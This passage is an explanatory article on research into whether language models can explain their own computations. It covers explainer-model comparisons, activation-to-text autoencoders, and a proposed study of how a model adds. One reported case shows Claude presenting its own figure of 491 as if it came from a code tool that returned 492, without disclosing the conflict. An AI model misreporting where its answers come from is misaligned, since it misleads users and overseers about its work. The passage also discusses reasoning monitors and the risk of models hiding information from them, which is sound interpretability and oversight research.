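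Llama also needed little training data, which matters because finding and labelling features is expensive. Li and colleagues report that with 0.8% of the training features, or 1,024 per layer, it did about as well as the nearest-neighbour method with all of them. Their percentages imply that Llama had a label score of about 54, slightly below nearest neighbour's 58.5, and beat nearest neighbour on the other measures. Qwen would have scored only about 25 with the same small dataset.

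### Does a model have privileged access to itself?

Li and colleagues explain the results with the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. Llama 3.1 8B did beat Qwen3-8B on every measure, and on whole activations it beat a Llama model almost nine times its size.

But closely related models explained the target about as well as its own copy did. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and similar training, matched Llama 3.1 8B throughout. When the target was Gemma 2 9B, its instruction-trained version had a label score of 57.1, compared with 43.5 for the target's own copy and 34.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. These results contradict privileged access if it means that a model explains itself better than any other model can.

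The explainers' scores depended largely on how similar their activations were to those of the target, Llama 3.1 8B. By one measure, the similarity was 97% for Llama 3 8B, 21% for the 70B model and 0.1% for Qwen. A model with different activations has to learn to convert the target's activations into its own format. Much of the 70B model's disadvantage came from this conversion, since its score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when the researchers trained its converter in advance instead of starting from random values.

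Singh and colleagues argue that such an advantage follows from the architecture and isn't evidence of introspection, because a model works in its own format by construction, while any other model needs a translation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines privileged access more strictly, as access to internal variables that outsiders can't reliably work out from the model's behaviour. The comparison between explainers doesn't test for such access, because the researchers give every explainer the feature it has to describe. The survey also cites a finding that models guessed their own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, no better than they guessed that of other models.

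#### Prediction without looking

Qwen3-8B was the main target model in the patching and hint experiments. An answer counted as correct only if the explainer predicted both whether the output would change and what it would be.

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without seeing the activation | 59.9% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
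| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Qwen again explained itself better than Llama explained it. But Qwen's score fell only about four points when the researchers withheld the activation they were going to insert, and it still beat a Llama explainer that was given the activation. Most of Qwen's advantage therefore can't come from reading that activation. The same was true when Llama was the target.

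A likely explanation is that a copy of Qwen can answer the question itself. The patch left the target's answer unchanged in about half the cases, and in these the explainer only had to give its usual answer. It could handle the hint similarly, by answering the question without the hint. A copy is well suited to this, but it can re-run a computation without observing how the computation works, just as a calculator can predict the output of an identical calculator without containing a description of how it multiplies.

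### From single facts to a method

Training changes only the explainer and leaves the target fixed, so it can't disturb the computation under study. But the result is two models, one that solves the task and one that describes how the other works. Fine-tuning also changes the explainer's internals, so its descriptions may no longer be true of itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

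The accuracy of the answers also depends on the quality of the tools. When the researchers examined 100 descriptions with the lowest possible label score, they found the explainer at fault in only about 27. They attributed about 43 to poor labels, and most of the others to judging errors or features too rarely active to describe. For example, Neuronpedia had labelled one feature as technical terms about computation, although it was active on phrases like "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts.

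An explainer can outperform its labels in this way if the labels' errors are random, because random errors have no consistent pattern to learn. If the labelling model repeatedly makes the same mistake, the explainer will probably learn the mistake and get the top score for it. Inspecting the lowest-scoring descriptions would not reveal the mistake.

A larger gap remains between describing a feature and stating a procedure. In the graph for 36 + 59, an ideal explainer could label one feature "numbers ending in 6" and another "sums near 92", but it would still have to select these from thousands of others and describe how they combine to give 95. The labels also describe what activates a feature, which may not show how the feature affects the answer. Patching questions come closer because they concern cause and effect, but each covers only one change. None of the three kinds of question requires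 a model to explain how it got its answer, so it could answer them all correctly and still falsely claim that it carried the 1.

### Translating activity into text

Researchers can also train a model to describe activations without any correct descriptions to learn from. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of a Claude model. One writes a short text about an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the writer when the reconstruction is close to the original. The researchers score reconstructions like R² in the coin experiment, so always guessing the average activation would score 0. Before reinforcement learning, both copies trained on ordinary summaries of text, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4.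 The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. But the score fell only slightly when the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The team also tested whether the texts describe something that affects the model's output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet to complete, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, turned both versions of the text back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house".

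That edit could have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. In a stricter test, a user asked for an odd number while the prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text, Claude gave odd numbers more often, and a random change to the activation had a smaller effect. This edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward.

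#### Where Claude got 491

In one case, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, so a reader would think the number came from the tool. The texts suggested that Claude had worked out 491 while reading the question and then used that result instead of the tool's.

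An attribution graph supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active when Claude read the question, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92, active on the tool's output. Unlike Claude's reply, the translation correctly identified where the answer came from. However, it did not show how Claude calculated 491, and the researchers selected this case.

#### How reliable are the translations?

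The texts often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers could check claims about the passage by reading it, but they couldn't check claims about the model's thinking, which may be more or less accurate.

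In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. The team had long aimed to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but this has proved difficult. One reason for the change is that written reasoning may reveal less and less. For instance, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

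Translation into text has proved more manageable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it in production. But Lindsey cautions that these tools are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A monitor can be useful even if it detects only a general theme, such as an intention to mislead a grader, but a description of arithmetic depends on specifics, which the translations most often get wrong.

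### Teaching a model to say how it really adds

No published study appears to have trained a model to describe how it actually does arithmetic and then re-examined its circuits. Dalton looked for carries in Olmo before and after reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded correct answers. Balter and colleagues trained models on written methods of multiplication but did not trace how the models multiplied.

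Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model for such a study because researchers have already analyzed how it does addition and labelled its features. Fine-tuning it on one correct account of how it adds would be the simplest plan, but it has two problems. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether such models use a helix or a bag of heuristics, so it is unclear which account would be correct. The model could also easily memorize a single account and recite it, just as it might recite the explanation about carrying digits.

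Training on the results of interventions would avoid both problems. For example, while a model adds 31 and 51, researchers could change its internal record of the last digit of 31 from 1 to 9 without changing its estimate of the number's size. A model that carries would add 9 and 1, carry the 1 and answer 90. A model that combines a last digit with a separate estimate near 82 would answer 80. Researchers can observe which answer the model gives, and that answer doesn't depend on how they describe its circuit.

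They could train the model to predict thousands of such results and teach it to write full explanations using other tasks whose circuits they have traced. They would then ask how it adds, a question absent from the training data. The model that does the sums would have to be the one they train, because a fixed target can't show whether the training changes the arithmetic. Repeating the interventions afterwards could lead to any of these results:

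| Circuit after training | Explanation after training | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Describes the circuit | The explanation improved |
| Changed | Describes the new circuit | The arithmetic and the explanation changed together |
| Changed | Describes the old circuit | The explanation became outdated |
| Unchanged | Still describes carrying | The training didn't reach the explanation |

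Even an accurate explanation might be a guess based on the training examples. To test this, researchers could fine-tune Llama on sums with long chains of carries until interventions showed that it had begun to carry, without giving it any new explanations. If its explanations depended on its circuit, they should now mention carrying. Researchers could also train Qwen3-8B on the same intervention results. If Qwen explained Llama's addition as well as Llama did, the task would not require self-knowledge.

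Ordinary fine-tuning may not be enough to make a model's reports depend on its internals. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report simple signals in their own activations, and found that plain fine-tuning produced reports that did not causally depend on those signals. Intervening on the signals during training reduced this problem. Researchers could likewise alter a model's addition circuit during training and reward the model for describing the altered circuit.

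Without deeper changes, the model may also be unable to report how it adds. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present evidence that a model can report only a privileged set of its representations, while much more of its processing runs automatically. If addition is part of that automatic processing, training would first have to make it reportable, which could change how the model adds.
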